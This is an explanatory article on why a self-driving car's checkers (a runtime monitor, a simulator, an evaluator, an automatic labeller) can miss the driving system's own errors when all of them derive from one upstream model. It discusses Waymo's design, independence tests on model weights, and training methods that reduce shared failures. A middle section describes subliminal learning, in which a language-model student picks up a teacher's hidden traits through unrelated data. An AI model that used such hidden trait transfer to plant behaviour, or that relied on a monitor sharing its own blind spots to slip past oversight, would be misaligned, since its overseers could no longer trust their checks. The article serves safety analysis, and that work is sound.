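Besides parallel channels, developers use other components to catch a driving system's errors. A runtime monitor checks the car's plans while it drives. A simulator recreates situations too rare or dangerous to practise on the road, an evaluator searches recorded drives for mistakes, and an automatic labeller marks the objects in images used for further training. If these components come from the same upstream model as the driving system, they may miss the errors that system is most likely to make.

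### Catching errors of the same origin

An error escapes when the driving system makes it and the checker misses it:

rate of escaped errors = rate of driving errors × share of those errors that the checker misses.

The last factor concerns this driving system's own errors, but it is easier to measure on errors that engineers planted or older software made. Suppose a checker catches 95% of planted errors, and the driving system makes 1,000 errors in a million miles. The developer would expect the checker to miss 50 of them. If the checker catches only half of the driving system's errors, because the two systems misjudge the same objects, it misses 500.

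Like a parallel channel, an evaluator that shares the driver's weakness makes the car less safe, but it also makes the car look safer than it is, because developers use it to count errors. In this example, the evaluator flags 500 errors. A developer who trusts the figure of 95% divides 500 by 0.95 and concludes that the system made about 526 errors, little more than half the true number.

### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

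*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 blog post by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes three systems powered by one upstream model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates traffic for training and testing the Driver, and the Critic evaluates how well it drives.

Part of that model combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and features. Another part, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder then uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car.

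Waymo adapts the model separately to driving, simulation and evaluation. These three teachers are too large to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo distils each into smaller students. The Critic therefore learns from a teacher trained for evaluation, while the Driver learns from one trained for driving. The Critic also works on recorded drives, so it could use frames from after a mistake, when a figure that was 12 pixels wide may fill much of the image. These differences could remove many shared errors, but Waymo has not published how often the Critic misses what the Driver missed.

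The Simulator's origin is more mixed, because it builds on a pretrained model that the Driver may not share. In a separate post, Waymo says the World Model that generates its simulated scenes is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied set of videos. According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry learn only from a company's own road data, which limits what they can generate. Waymo does not say whether Genie 3 and Gemini share training data.

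Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, explains why the company prefers fewer, larger models. Separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights became unmaintainable at scale, while large models make better use of data and computing power. Waymo also warns that without a discerning Critic to evaluate it, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Waymo does not discuss whether a Critic from the same upstream model as the Driver would reduce that risk less than one from elsewhere.

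### The onboard validation layer

Waymo's cars also have a runtime monitor, which Waymo calls an independent validation layer and a separate, AI-based safety system in the August post. It checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo built it with techniques that include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties.

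Neither post identifies the model the layer's weights came from, the layer's training data, or its inputs on the road. In the December post, Waymo lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the Foundation Model's decoder, so some information may pass from the Driver's side to the layer. The layer might also read the sensors directly. An outsider therefore can't tell whether it shares the Driver's weaknesses.

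Whether a monitor is redundant depends on its inputs as much as its weights. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 19 metres to stop. A person stands 30 metres ahead, and the driving system plans to continue at the same speed. A monitor whose object list includes the person rejects the plan. But if the monitor gets its list from the driving system, and the list omits the person, the plan satisfies every rule about speed and distance. A monitor with separate weights would accept the plan if it used that list, while one built on the same upstream model might reject it by using lidar measurements directly.

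### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury, whoever was at fault. Quartz (2026) reports a 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians and says the research was peer-reviewed.

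These figures are strong evidence about the whole system, including any faults that got past every check, and they don't depend on the Critic. Waymo updates its public safety figures on the same schedule as the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. If the common origin of the driver, its checker and its tests often led to injuries, that should be visible in the crash rates.

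They are much less informative about rare objects. If Waymo's cars encounter a certain unusual road user once every 10 million miles, they encountered it about 22 times in this period. Even if none of those encounters ended in a crash, the chance of a crash per encounter could be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. According to Quartz, analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

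### How one fault could pass every check

The following fault is invented, and nothing in Waymo's posts suggests its cars have it. The example follows the loop Waymo describes, in which the Critic flags poor driving, engineers turn the flagged events into better training examples, and the Simulator and Critic test the result before Waymo approves it for release under its safety framework.

Suppose an upstream model poorly represents handcyclists, who lie back on low tricycles and pedal with their arms. Its features for a handcyclist resemble those for roadside debris, so a driving system built on it passes a handcyclist with half a metre to spare, as it would pass debris.

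The evaluator examines the recording with features from the same upstream model. It classifies the event as a smooth drive past an unimportant object and flags nothing, so the engineers never see it. If the frames enter the training data for some other reason, the automatic labeller marks the handcyclist as debris, and further training reinforces the mistake.

An engineer may still think of handcyclists and request some in simulation. The simulator produces ordinary upright cyclists on slightly smaller bicycles, and the driving system passes them at a safe distance. The test report then records that the system handles handcyclists well. The developer now has four results that seem reassuring but all have the same cause.

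The error goes undetected only if every component fails. The evaluator might recognise the handcyclist once the car is alongside, and a simulator built on a different pretrained model might render the tricycle correctly. Sharing a model makes it more likely that all the components fail together, but how much more likely is unknown.

### Evidence from outside the loop

Records made without the upstream model, such as those from school officials in Texas and Georgia, can provide a check that doesn't depend on it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars near school buses, and Atlanta schools recorded six more. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's software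 remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Regulators have also acted on incidents at roadworks. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers a recall in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways in November after a series of such incidents, and that Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had been reported from the closed-freeway events. None of these reports attributes the incidents to a common upstream model, and the causes may be quite different.

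Developers can use records from outside observers to test an evaluator as well as the car. If observers record 20 driving errors and the evaluator had flagged 8 of them, its catch rate for that kind of error is about 40%, whatever it scored on planted errors. The estimate is rough because observers notice some errors more easily than others.

Human reviewers provide another check only if they also watch drives that the evaluator did not flag. If 1 recording in 100,000 contains the fault, reviewers need about 300,000 random recordings for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Raw lidar returns, the distances measured before any network interprets them, can narrow the search. A simple program can use them to detect solid objects in or beside the car's path, without identifying them, and select recordings where an object is missing from the driving system's list or the car passed one too closely.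 If the program selects 1 recording in 1,000 and catches half of the faulty ones, 1 in 200 of the selected recordings contains the fault, and reviewers need only about 600 of them for the same 95% chance.

The lidar returns have to come from real drives. Waymo says its World Model also generates lidar data by transferring knowledge from two-dimensional video, so the simulated returns reflect what the model learned about an object's shape. The model can also convert dashcam footage into simulations, which at least start from objects that someone filmed.

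Waymo already uses evidence of this kind. Its August post mentions feedback from riders and communities, and expert human judgment in deployment decisions.

### What students take from their teachers

Distillation can pass on a teacher's faults along with its abilities. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) lists common precautions, such as discarding the teacher's low-confidence outputs, but points out that the student still learns by imitation. Distillation may pass on repairs less reliably than faults. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), researchers distilled models trained to ignore misleading cues, and in many cases the students relied on those cues more than their teachers did. A repair to an upstream model might therefore not reach the driving system or its evaluator.

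Some traits can pass from one model to another even through training data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in language models in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student had the same base model, but not when the base models differed.

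A linear model helps to explain why the starting point matters. Let the student start with weights w, and let the teacher have weights w + d, where d is the change that gave it the trait. The teacher's output for an input x exceeds the student's by d · x. One training step to reduce the squared difference, at learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

η(d · x) x.

The dot product of this change with d is η(d · x)², which is never negative, so each step moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was, whatever x is about. If the student starts from different weights w′, the step reduces the whole difference w + d − w′, and the trait may be a tiny part of that difference.

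Later experiments disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a method known as LoRA, but not with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 97.9% of answers under the system prompt used in its training and in 0.9% under another. In contrast, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained the effect with full fine-tuning of a small model. They also found weaker transfer between different models:

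| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Each figure is the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two model families in experiments with larger models.

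A separate test by Tang and colleagues is closer to ordinary distillation, because the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and models with the same origin had no consistent advantage. Transfer dropped sharply when the researchers removed animal names from the comparison, so much of it came directly through those names. In this setting, using a different base model offers little protection from a teacher's preferences.

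### Subliminal learning and images

The closest evidence to perception comes from Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. They trained 56 student versions of a model that processes both text and images, using number sequences alone. In 53 of them, the features of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher model's topic. For animals and colours, the average shift was about 5% of the distance between pictures of the topic and pictures of similar things. The shift was just as large when the teacher expressed hatred of the topic, so the students had acquired the topic rather than the teacher's opinion of it.

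This is weak evidence about cars. The training changed only the language model, not the image encoder. Amjith and colleagues measured shifts in features rather than missed objects, and a 5% shift may not change any detections. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a teacher that misses one type of road user can pass on that blind spot through images containing no such road users. Wrong labels are a more immediate danger, because a student built on any base model can learn errors from them.

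The results still matter to a developer investigating a fault, because removing every picture of handcyclists that the labeller got wrong may not remove all of the teacher's influence, particularly if the student began from the same weights.

### Testing weights for a common origin

An assessor who suspects that two components have an undisclosed common origin can compare their weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models began from independent random weights. The tests use the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. Unit 17 of one model has no special relation to unit 17 of another if the two were trained from separate random weights, whereas fine-tuning a model changes its units without reordering them.

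The simplest test shuffles the units of one model 99 times and compares each version with the other model. If the models are independent, the original order should match no better than the shuffled ones. If it matches better than all 99, the result is significant at p = 0.01. Faster versions of the test can give far smaller p-values.

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 language models with the same architecture. The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible ones, even though one model had undergone additional training equal to 37.5% of its ancestor's. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2. They did not wrongly flag as related two models trained on the same data from different random weights.

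A supplier could defeat the basic test by reordering a model's units, which doesn't change its outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test that first matches similar units. It also works across architectures and can locate the layers one model took from another, though only experiments support its error rate.

The main limitation for a design like Waymo's is that the tests classify a distilled student model as independent of its teacher if the student started from fresh random weights, even if it learned everything from the teacher's outputs. A driving system and an evaluator could therefore both pass as independent after learning the same mistakes from one upstream model. The tests also can't distinguish between one model descending from the other and both descending from a third. Zhu and colleagues tried the tests only on language models. An assessor also needs access to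 the weights, which suppliers may refuse.

### Comparing outputs

Outputs are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which was built directly on Llama 2, differed more from it in next-word probabilities than two unrelated models did.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a more useful signal with file compression. If two texts follow similar patterns, compressing them together saves space. Let C(x) and C(y) be their compressed sizes, and C(xy) the size when compressed together. The distance between them is

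(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

Two texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 190 bytes together have a distance of (190 − 100)/120, or 0.75. If they had nothing in common, they would take 220 bytes together and the distance would be 1. Tieman and Markou subtracted the part of the distance that shuffled versions of the texts could explain, which leaves differences in how the models order their text.

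One study collected up to 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 language models, then compared all 703 pairs of models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with a greater distance between their open-ended answers gave the same wrong benchmark answers less often. After allowing for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers, the rank correlation between distance and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on every benchmark. That accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs, which is too little to show whether a particular evaluator is independent of a particular driving system.

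The method doesn't identify ancestors either, because two models may write alike due to a common checkpoint, similar training texts or similar instructions. Tieman and Markou tested only text, and it is unclear whether lists of object boxes would have enough of a pattern for compression to detect.

### Lineage records and supplier declarations

Lineage records can show relations between components that tests miss. For each component, a useful record would list the starting checkpoint and its checksum, any teacher model whose outputs the component learned to reproduce, and the models that labelled, selected or scored its training data. It would also list what the component receives from other components while the car is driving. An assessor could then see, for example, that an evaluator built on a separate checkpoint had learned from labels made by the driving system's teacher.

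A company that builds all of these components itself can keep the record as it trains them. A carmaker that buys them needs declarations from its suppliers, who may need the same information from theirs. A supplier can give an honest but incomplete answer, for example if it bought labelled images from a firm that does not disclose which model made the labels.

An assessor with access to the weights can use a test like that of Zhu and colleagues to look for evidence against a supplier's declaration that it trained a monitor from random weights. To check a declaration that no other model served as a teacher or labeller, the assessor has to inspect training logs and data contracts, because the finished weights may contain no trace that current tests can detect.

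## Ways to make channels fail less often together

A developer can use a lineage record to see what two channels have in common. To make the channels fail together less often, the developer has to change the training data, the upstream model, the training loss, the task or the sensor. Most of these changes reduce accuracy or require more data or computing time, and some have increased joint failures in experiments.

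### Separate data, architectures and starting weights

In one set of experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and the photographs of CIFAR-10. The networks in a pair had either the same or separate training images, the same or slightly different architectures, and starting weights from the same or different random distributions.

Training on separate images was the only change that clearly lowered the error correlation, to about 0.58 on letters and 0.66 on photographs. Changing the architecture or the starting weights changed it by at most 0.01. The architecture test was weak, because one network just had an extra layer. Among the 82 classifiers that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared, a larger difference in architecture lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.68.

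Separate data helps less if the developer gets it by splitting an existing collection, because each network then learns from fewer images. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) reports how often at least one network in an ensemble was right, which also gives the joint failure rate. The researchers compared networks trained on all the images with networks trained on random samples. Each sample was as large as the full collection but contained repeats, so it left out about 37% of the images. All the networks started from different random weights.

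| Ensemble | All networks wrong, full collection | All networks wrong, random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks, CIFAR-10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Four networks, CIFAR-100 | 21.4% | 24.8% |
| Five networks like AlexNet, ImageNet | 29.6% | 30.4% |
| Five Network-in-Network models, ImageNet | 26.4% | 27.1% |

Joint failures rose in all four cases. A carmaker avoids this increase by sending out a second fleet to collect new images, but it has to pay for the driving and the labeling.

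### A loss that penalises shared mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make different mistakes. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that a network gives to the correct answer. They added λ · J to it, where

J = −(1/M) · Σ [ W₁(x) · log(1 − p₂(h₁(x))) + W₂(x) · log(1 − p₁(h₂(x))) ].

The sum covers M training images x. The terms mean the following:

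- h₁(x) is the answer network 1 gives.
- W₁(x) is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the penalty applies only to mistakes.
- p₂(h₁(x)) is the probability that network 2 gives to network 1's answer. The closer it is to 1, the larger the penalty.
- The other half of the formula does the same with the networks exchanged.
- λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

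Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and network 1 answers "post". The table gives three possible outputs of network 2:

| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Post | Ordinary loss | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The penalty discourages the two networks from giving the same wrong answer, but not from giving different wrong answers. It is as low when network 2 answers "cyclist" as when it answers correctly. If the only answers are "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the networks always give the same wrong answer when both fail, and the penalty on network 2 equals its ordinary loss. Each network's training then gives 1 + λ times as much weight to the images that the other network gets wrong.

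On letters, the best setting was about λ = 7.5. It reduced the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the combined output's accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%, although the individual networks became slightly less accurate. According to the joint-failure formula, the original pair failed together on about 6.5% of letters. With a correlation of 0.5, the networks fail together less often than that as long as each one's error rate, originally about 9%, stays below about 11.6%.

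With λ = 200, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy fell to about 72%. Two networks that were each 72% accurate would both fail on 7.8% of letters even if their errors were independent, so the loss of accuracy outweighed any possible gain from lower correlation.

The penalty worked mainly on images where the networks were already unsure. With λ = 7.5, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.07 among the most uncertain eighth of letters but stayed at 0.96 or higher among the most confident half. In a car, confident errors are more dangerous because neither channel's score gives any warning.

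The team then trained five networks together on letters:

| Training | Mean error correlation | Accuracy of individual networks | At least one right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, no penalty | 0.67 | 91% | 96% | 85% |
| λ = 1 | 0.65 | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| λ = 10 | 0.53 | 85% to 91% | 97% | 76% |
| λ = 100 | 0.43 | 39% to 91% | 93% | 30% |

At λ = 100, one network stayed at 91% while the other four became much worse. The last column matters for false alarms, because a car that brakes whenever any channel reports an obstacle would be unusable if at least one network were wrong on 70% of images. Gottschalk and colleagues could reduce the mean correlation to zero, but the share of letters that at least one network classified correctly then fell. Another loss, which penalised the correlation directly, produced negative correlations but improved the ensemble even less.

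Training the networks to make their combined output right does not replace a penalty on shared mistakes. When Lee and colleagues trained ensembles to minimise the loss of their averaged probabilities, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 77.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.9% to 49.8% for the AlexNet-like networks on ImageNet, which they attribute to a lack of diversity. They also report that at least one network was significantly more likely to be right when the loss let networks specialise. But specialists are poorly suited to redundant channels, because each channel has to do the whole task when the other is out of service.

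### Different views of the same object

Giving the networks different inputs lowered the correlation between their errors much more than the penalty did. When Gottschalk and colleagues' five networks each viewed the same digit from a different angle, the mean error correlation was 0.24 without any penalty, compared with 0.67 for the five networks that read the same letters.

The individual networks were 70% to 82% accurate, much weaker than those trained on letters. All five still failed together on only about 3% of digits, compared with about 4% of letters. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it shows that weak networks with different inputs can fail together less often than stronger networks with the same input. Independent networks with the same accuracies would all have failed on about 0.1% of digits.

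Adding the penalty did not help here. The share of digits that at least one network classified correctly stayed at 97% for small values of λ and fell to 88% at λ = 100. Gottschalk and colleagues leave open whether such a penalty would help with real sensors and harder tasks.

All these experiments used small academic datasets, with letters 28 pixels wide and photographs 32 pixels wide. The networks had two or three convolutional layers, and none started from a pretrained checkpoint. The effects may go in the same direction for a car's perception channels, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

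### A second upstream model, or none

For developers who start from pretrained checkpoints, the most direct change is to build one channel on a second pretrained model that has different training data and a different objective. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' figures suggest that this prevents about a fifth of joint failures between image classifiers of similar accuracy. Musso and colleagues' results suggest a much larger benefit against deliberate attacks.

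The developer can also train one channel from random weights. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, tested this for object detection, which is closer to driving than the classification of single objects. They trained the same detector on COCO from an ImageNet checkpoint and from random weights. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding objects, avoiding false detections and placing boxes accurately:

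| COCO training images | From ImageNet checkpoint | From random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 images or more, the detector trained from scratch was as good as the pretrained one, but it needed longer training. After 180,000 steps on the full collection, it scored 36.8, against 40.3 for the pretrained detector, and it caught up only after about three times as many steps. Counting pretraining, the two methods process about the same number of pixels, roughly 9 trillion each. Pretraining saves the developer computing time mainly because someone else has already done it.

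The number of images is an imperfect guide to whether a developer has enough data. On PASCAL VOC, an older collection with 15,000 training images, the detector trained from scratch scored 77.6 and the pretrained one 82.7. He and colleagues suspect the cause is that VOC has fewer labelled objects per image, 2.3 compared with about 7 in COCO. A carmaker whose recordings consist mostly of empty highway could have the same problem even with a much larger collection.

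Because He and colleagues measured only accuracy, their results don't show whether the two detectors missed different objects. In Neyshabur and colleagues' clip-art experiment, the error correlation between a fine-tuned network and one trained from random weights was 0.52. The correlation could not have exceeded about 0.69, because the two networks had such different error rates. Detectors of equal accuracy may therefore have more errors in common.

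The comparison also used an ImageNet checkpoint from 2018. Newer backbones learn from far more images, and some have helped driving networks cope with unfamiliar conditions. A channel trained only on a carmaker's own recordings might match a channel built on one of these backbones on ordinary days but do worse in a snowstorm if the recordings don't include any.

*Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021) describes a separate pretraining stage that uses the target detection images instead of ImageNet, with the aim of training faster. A carmaker could pretrain one channel this way on its own recordings and avoid an outside upstream model. If it used the resulting checkpoint for both channels, they would still share an upstream model.

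### Several networks from one pretrained model

Many teams have only one suitable checkpoint. In *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022) tried to get more varied models from a single checkpoint of the language model BERT by fine-tuning different parts of it.

To select a part of the network, they fine-tuned all of it, removed the 10% of weights closest to zero and reset the others to their pretrained values. They repeated this until 30% of the weights were gone, then fine-tuned what remained. Changing only the random seed led them to remove almost the same weights every time. In the most successful version, they therefore added a penalty that shrank a different random set of weights for each network, so that different weights ended up near zero.

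On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, an ensemble of five ordinary fine-tuned networks scored 84.3%, and an ensemble of five such subnetworks scored 85.1%. Individually, the subnetworks were no better than the ordinary networks, so the gain came from combining them. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the gain was 0.3 points. On four other tasks, the subnetworks often failed to improve on the ordinary ensemble because each subnetwork was less accurate than a complete network.

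The error correlation between subnetworks was still about 0.62 on the first task. Every remaining weight started from the same checkpoint, so a fault that involves many weights could survive in all the subnetworks. The method requires several more rounds of fine-tuning for each network, which takes far less compute than pretraining a second model.

Networks can also share their early layers and separate later. Lee and colleagues built such "TreeNets" with five branches, using the AlexNet-like network on ImageNet:

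| Shared layers | Accuracy of the five branches together |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| First | 59.6% |
| First two | 59.3% |
| First three | 58.4% |
| First four | 57.7% |
| First five | 55.3% |
| Single network | 56.8% |

Sharing one or two layers did not measurably reduce accuracy and saved some computation. With the other network tested, sharing improved accuracy by about 1.5 points. But these figures come from averaged outputs on ordinary images. Ban and Dong's attack worked through the early layers, so two channels that share those layers could still be easy to defeat together, even if they rarely make the same mistakes on ordinary images.

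There seem to be no published tests of decorrelating losses or subnetworks on the large vision backbones of 2025 and 2026. The singular value ensembles of 2026 come closest, but they are designed to estimate prediction uncertainty, and nearly all the weights in every member come from one frozen checkpoint.

### Losses that push internal features apart

Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, penalized the features inside a network instead of its answers. They trained one ResNet-34 normally on CIFAR-10, then trained a second with an additional loss. At a chosen layer, a small linear network predicted the second network's features from those of the first. The better this prediction, the larger the penalty on the second network.

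The linear predictor prevents a network from avoiding the penalty by multiplying its features by a matrix that a later layer undoes, because the predictor would learn the same matrix. A network could still avoid the penalty by rearranging the same information in a nonlinear way.

The features became very different in the middle layers, but the errors changed much less:

| Pair of networks | Accuracy of the newer network | Error consistency | Accuracy together |
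|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | 94.7% | 0.52 | 95.4% |
| Features pushed apart at layer 13 | 94.6% | 0.44 | 95.7% |

With error consistency in place of correlation, the joint-failure formula gives joint failures on about 2.9% of pictures after independent training and about 2.5% with the penalty, a reduction of about an eighth with almost no loss of accuracy. With five networks the gain was smaller, from 95.9% to at most 96.1%. Wald and colleagues call the decrease in error consistency slight.

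The method trains the networks one after another, and the newer one needs access to the older one's features. Two suppliers who keep their weights secret could not use it. The experiments also did not include networks fine-tuned from a common checkpoint, where the penalty would have to counteract nearly identical starting features.

### When forced diversity does harm

Abe and colleagues found that rewarding diversity made most ensembles of large networks worse. They attribute this to images that the networks already classify confidently and correctly. A reward for disagreement cannot target only the images that the networks will get wrong, and most of the predictions it changed would have been right without it.

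The harm also appeared on full-size ImageNet images. Three ResNet-18s trained together reached 71.5% accuracy without a reward, 71.1% with a moderate reward, and 70.2% with a strong one.

This objection applies most directly to accurate classifiers whose outputs the developer averages. If a pedestrian detector misses only 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, a general reward for disagreement would act almost entirely on pedestrians that both channels already detect. Even a car that brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian would then have a weaker channel to rely on when the other fails.

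The objection applies to some of the methods above more than others. Abe and colleagues did not test losses on internal features, and Wald and colleagues' large networks improved slightly. Gottschalk and colleagues' penalty applies only to training images that a network gets wrong, which should protect easy images at moderate settings. But a large network may classify nearly all its training images correctly, so the penalty would have almost no images to act on.

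Abe and colleagues also found that large networks can benefit from forced diversity when they predict quantities instead of categories. If a pedestrian is 30 metres away and one channel estimates 33 metres while another estimates 27, their average is correct. Forced diversity could therefore improve estimates of an object's distance and size even where it makes classification worse.

### A different task, or no learned backbone

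One camera channel can detect pedestrians while another estimates the distance to every visible surface and reports anything that stands up from the road. The second channel can report a handcyclist as an obstacle without recognising them as a person. Both channels still depend on the same light, and if they share a frozen backbone, both are limited by its features.

Giving up pretraining may do the least harm on geometric tasks. By a strict standard for box placement, He and colleagues' detectors trained from scratch scored about one point higher than their pretrained ones. At locating points on the human body, such as joints, their models trained from scratch scored 65.6 without needing longer training, and the pretrained ones scored 65.5. ImageNet's labels identify what is in a picture but not where it is, which may be why pretraining helps so little with position. No published study seems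 to have counted how often a geometric channel and an object detector miss the same pedestrian.

A channel can also work without a learned backbone, as Gleirscher and colleagues recommend for trains. A simple program can remove lidar points on the road surface, group the rest by distance and report any group in the car's path. Suppose the lidar measures every 0.1 degrees horizontally and every 0.2 degrees vertically, and the program ignores everything below 30 centimetres. A pedestrian 50 centimetres wide and 1.7 metres tall produces about 46 usable points at 50 metres but only about 11 at 100 metres.

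Such a program cannot inherit a fault from a checkpoint, and it needs no labelled data and very little computing time. But it will report bushes and drifting plastic bags as obstacles, and it cannot predict that a person is about to step off the kerb. Its fixed rules also create blind spots. It can miss a person lying on the road who rises less than 30 centimetres above the surface, and a camera network whose training labels left such people out would miss the same person.

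### The choices side by side

The figures below come from different tasks, so they show what each method achieved in its own experiment and cannot rank the methods precisely.

| Design choice | Measured effect | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training images | Correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 on letters; joint failures no lower when the networks divide existing data | New recordings and labels, or lower accuracy | Small image classifiers |
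| Upstream model with other data and objective | Correlation from 0.76 to 0.54 | Lower accuracy if the second model is weaker | ImageNet classifiers |
| One channel from random weights | Equal accuracy with enough data; overlap of errors not measured | About three times as many training steps | Object detectors |
| Different subnetworks of one model | 0.7 and 0.3 points on two tasks, often no gain on four others | Extra rounds of fine-tuning | BERT, a language model |
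| Penalty on shared mistakes | Correlation from 0.71 to about 0.5 at the best setting | Joint training and some accuracy | Small image classifiers |
| Penalty on similar features | Correlation from 0.52 to 0.44 | Access to the other channel's features | CIFAR-10 classifiers |
| Different views or sensors | Correlation of 0.24 between views | More hardware, and weaker channels if a view is poor | Simulated views of digits |
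| Geometry, or no learned backbone | Not measured as a joint failure rate | More false alarms, less understanding of the scene | One simulated miss by Apollo that Autoware caught |

### A camera and a lidar with 60 milliseconds

Suppose a car has one camera and one lidar, and its computer has 60 milliseconds per scan for perception. The car brakes if either channel reports a pedestrian. Gottschalk and colleagues list several layouts for such a system, including one network that fuses both sensors, one network per sensor, and a committee of networks per sensor. Fusion would leave no separate channels, and committees would split the time among more networks, so the developer chooses one network per sensor. The developer must still decide how to divide the time between the two networks and where to get the lidar network's weights.

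The joint failure rate is the camera channel's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the lidar channel repeats. All the figures in the table are invented:

| Design | Time for camera and lidar | Camera misses per million | Lidar misses per million | Camera misses that the lidar repeats | Both miss, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint for both networks | 30 ms and 30 ms | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5% | 50 |
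| Lidar network from random weights | 30 ms and 30 ms | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Larger camera network, small lidar network from random weights | 50 ms and 10 ms | 800 | 6,000 | 4% | 32 |
| Lidar network from random weights, plus grouping of points | 30 ms and 30 ms | 1,000 | 1,700 | 1.5% | 15 |

Giving the camera network more processing time reduces its misses by a fifth, but the smaller lidar network repeats a larger share of them. The larger camera network would help only if that share stayed below 2.5%. It would also leave the car with a much weaker lidar channel when the sun blinds the camera. The last design is best on these figures if the car can tolerate the additional false alarms. The grouping program takes only 2 of the lidar channel's 30 milliseconds.

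The choice depends on whether there are enough labelled lidar scans. With too few, a network trained from random weights might repeat 6% of the camera's misses, and the design with one checkpoint would be safer. At least some of the scans should also be labelled by people, because labels from the camera network would pass on its mistakes.

The developer can check the most important figure, the share of the camera channel's misses that the lidar channel also makes, by running each version of the lidar channel on recordings of pedestrians the camera channel missed. Out of 1,000 such pedestrians, the version built on the common checkpoint is expected to miss 50 and the version trained from random weights 20, a clear difference. Out of 100, the expected counts are 5 and 2, and chance could easily reverse their order. If the camera channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, collecting 1,000 misses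 takes about a million labelled pedestrians.

If engineers find the camera channel's misses by looking for pedestrians that only the lidar channel detected, they exclude every joint failure, so the lidar channel will appear to repeat none of the camera's misses. Annotators can avoid this by working backwards from later frames, in which the same pedestrian is closer and easier to recognise.
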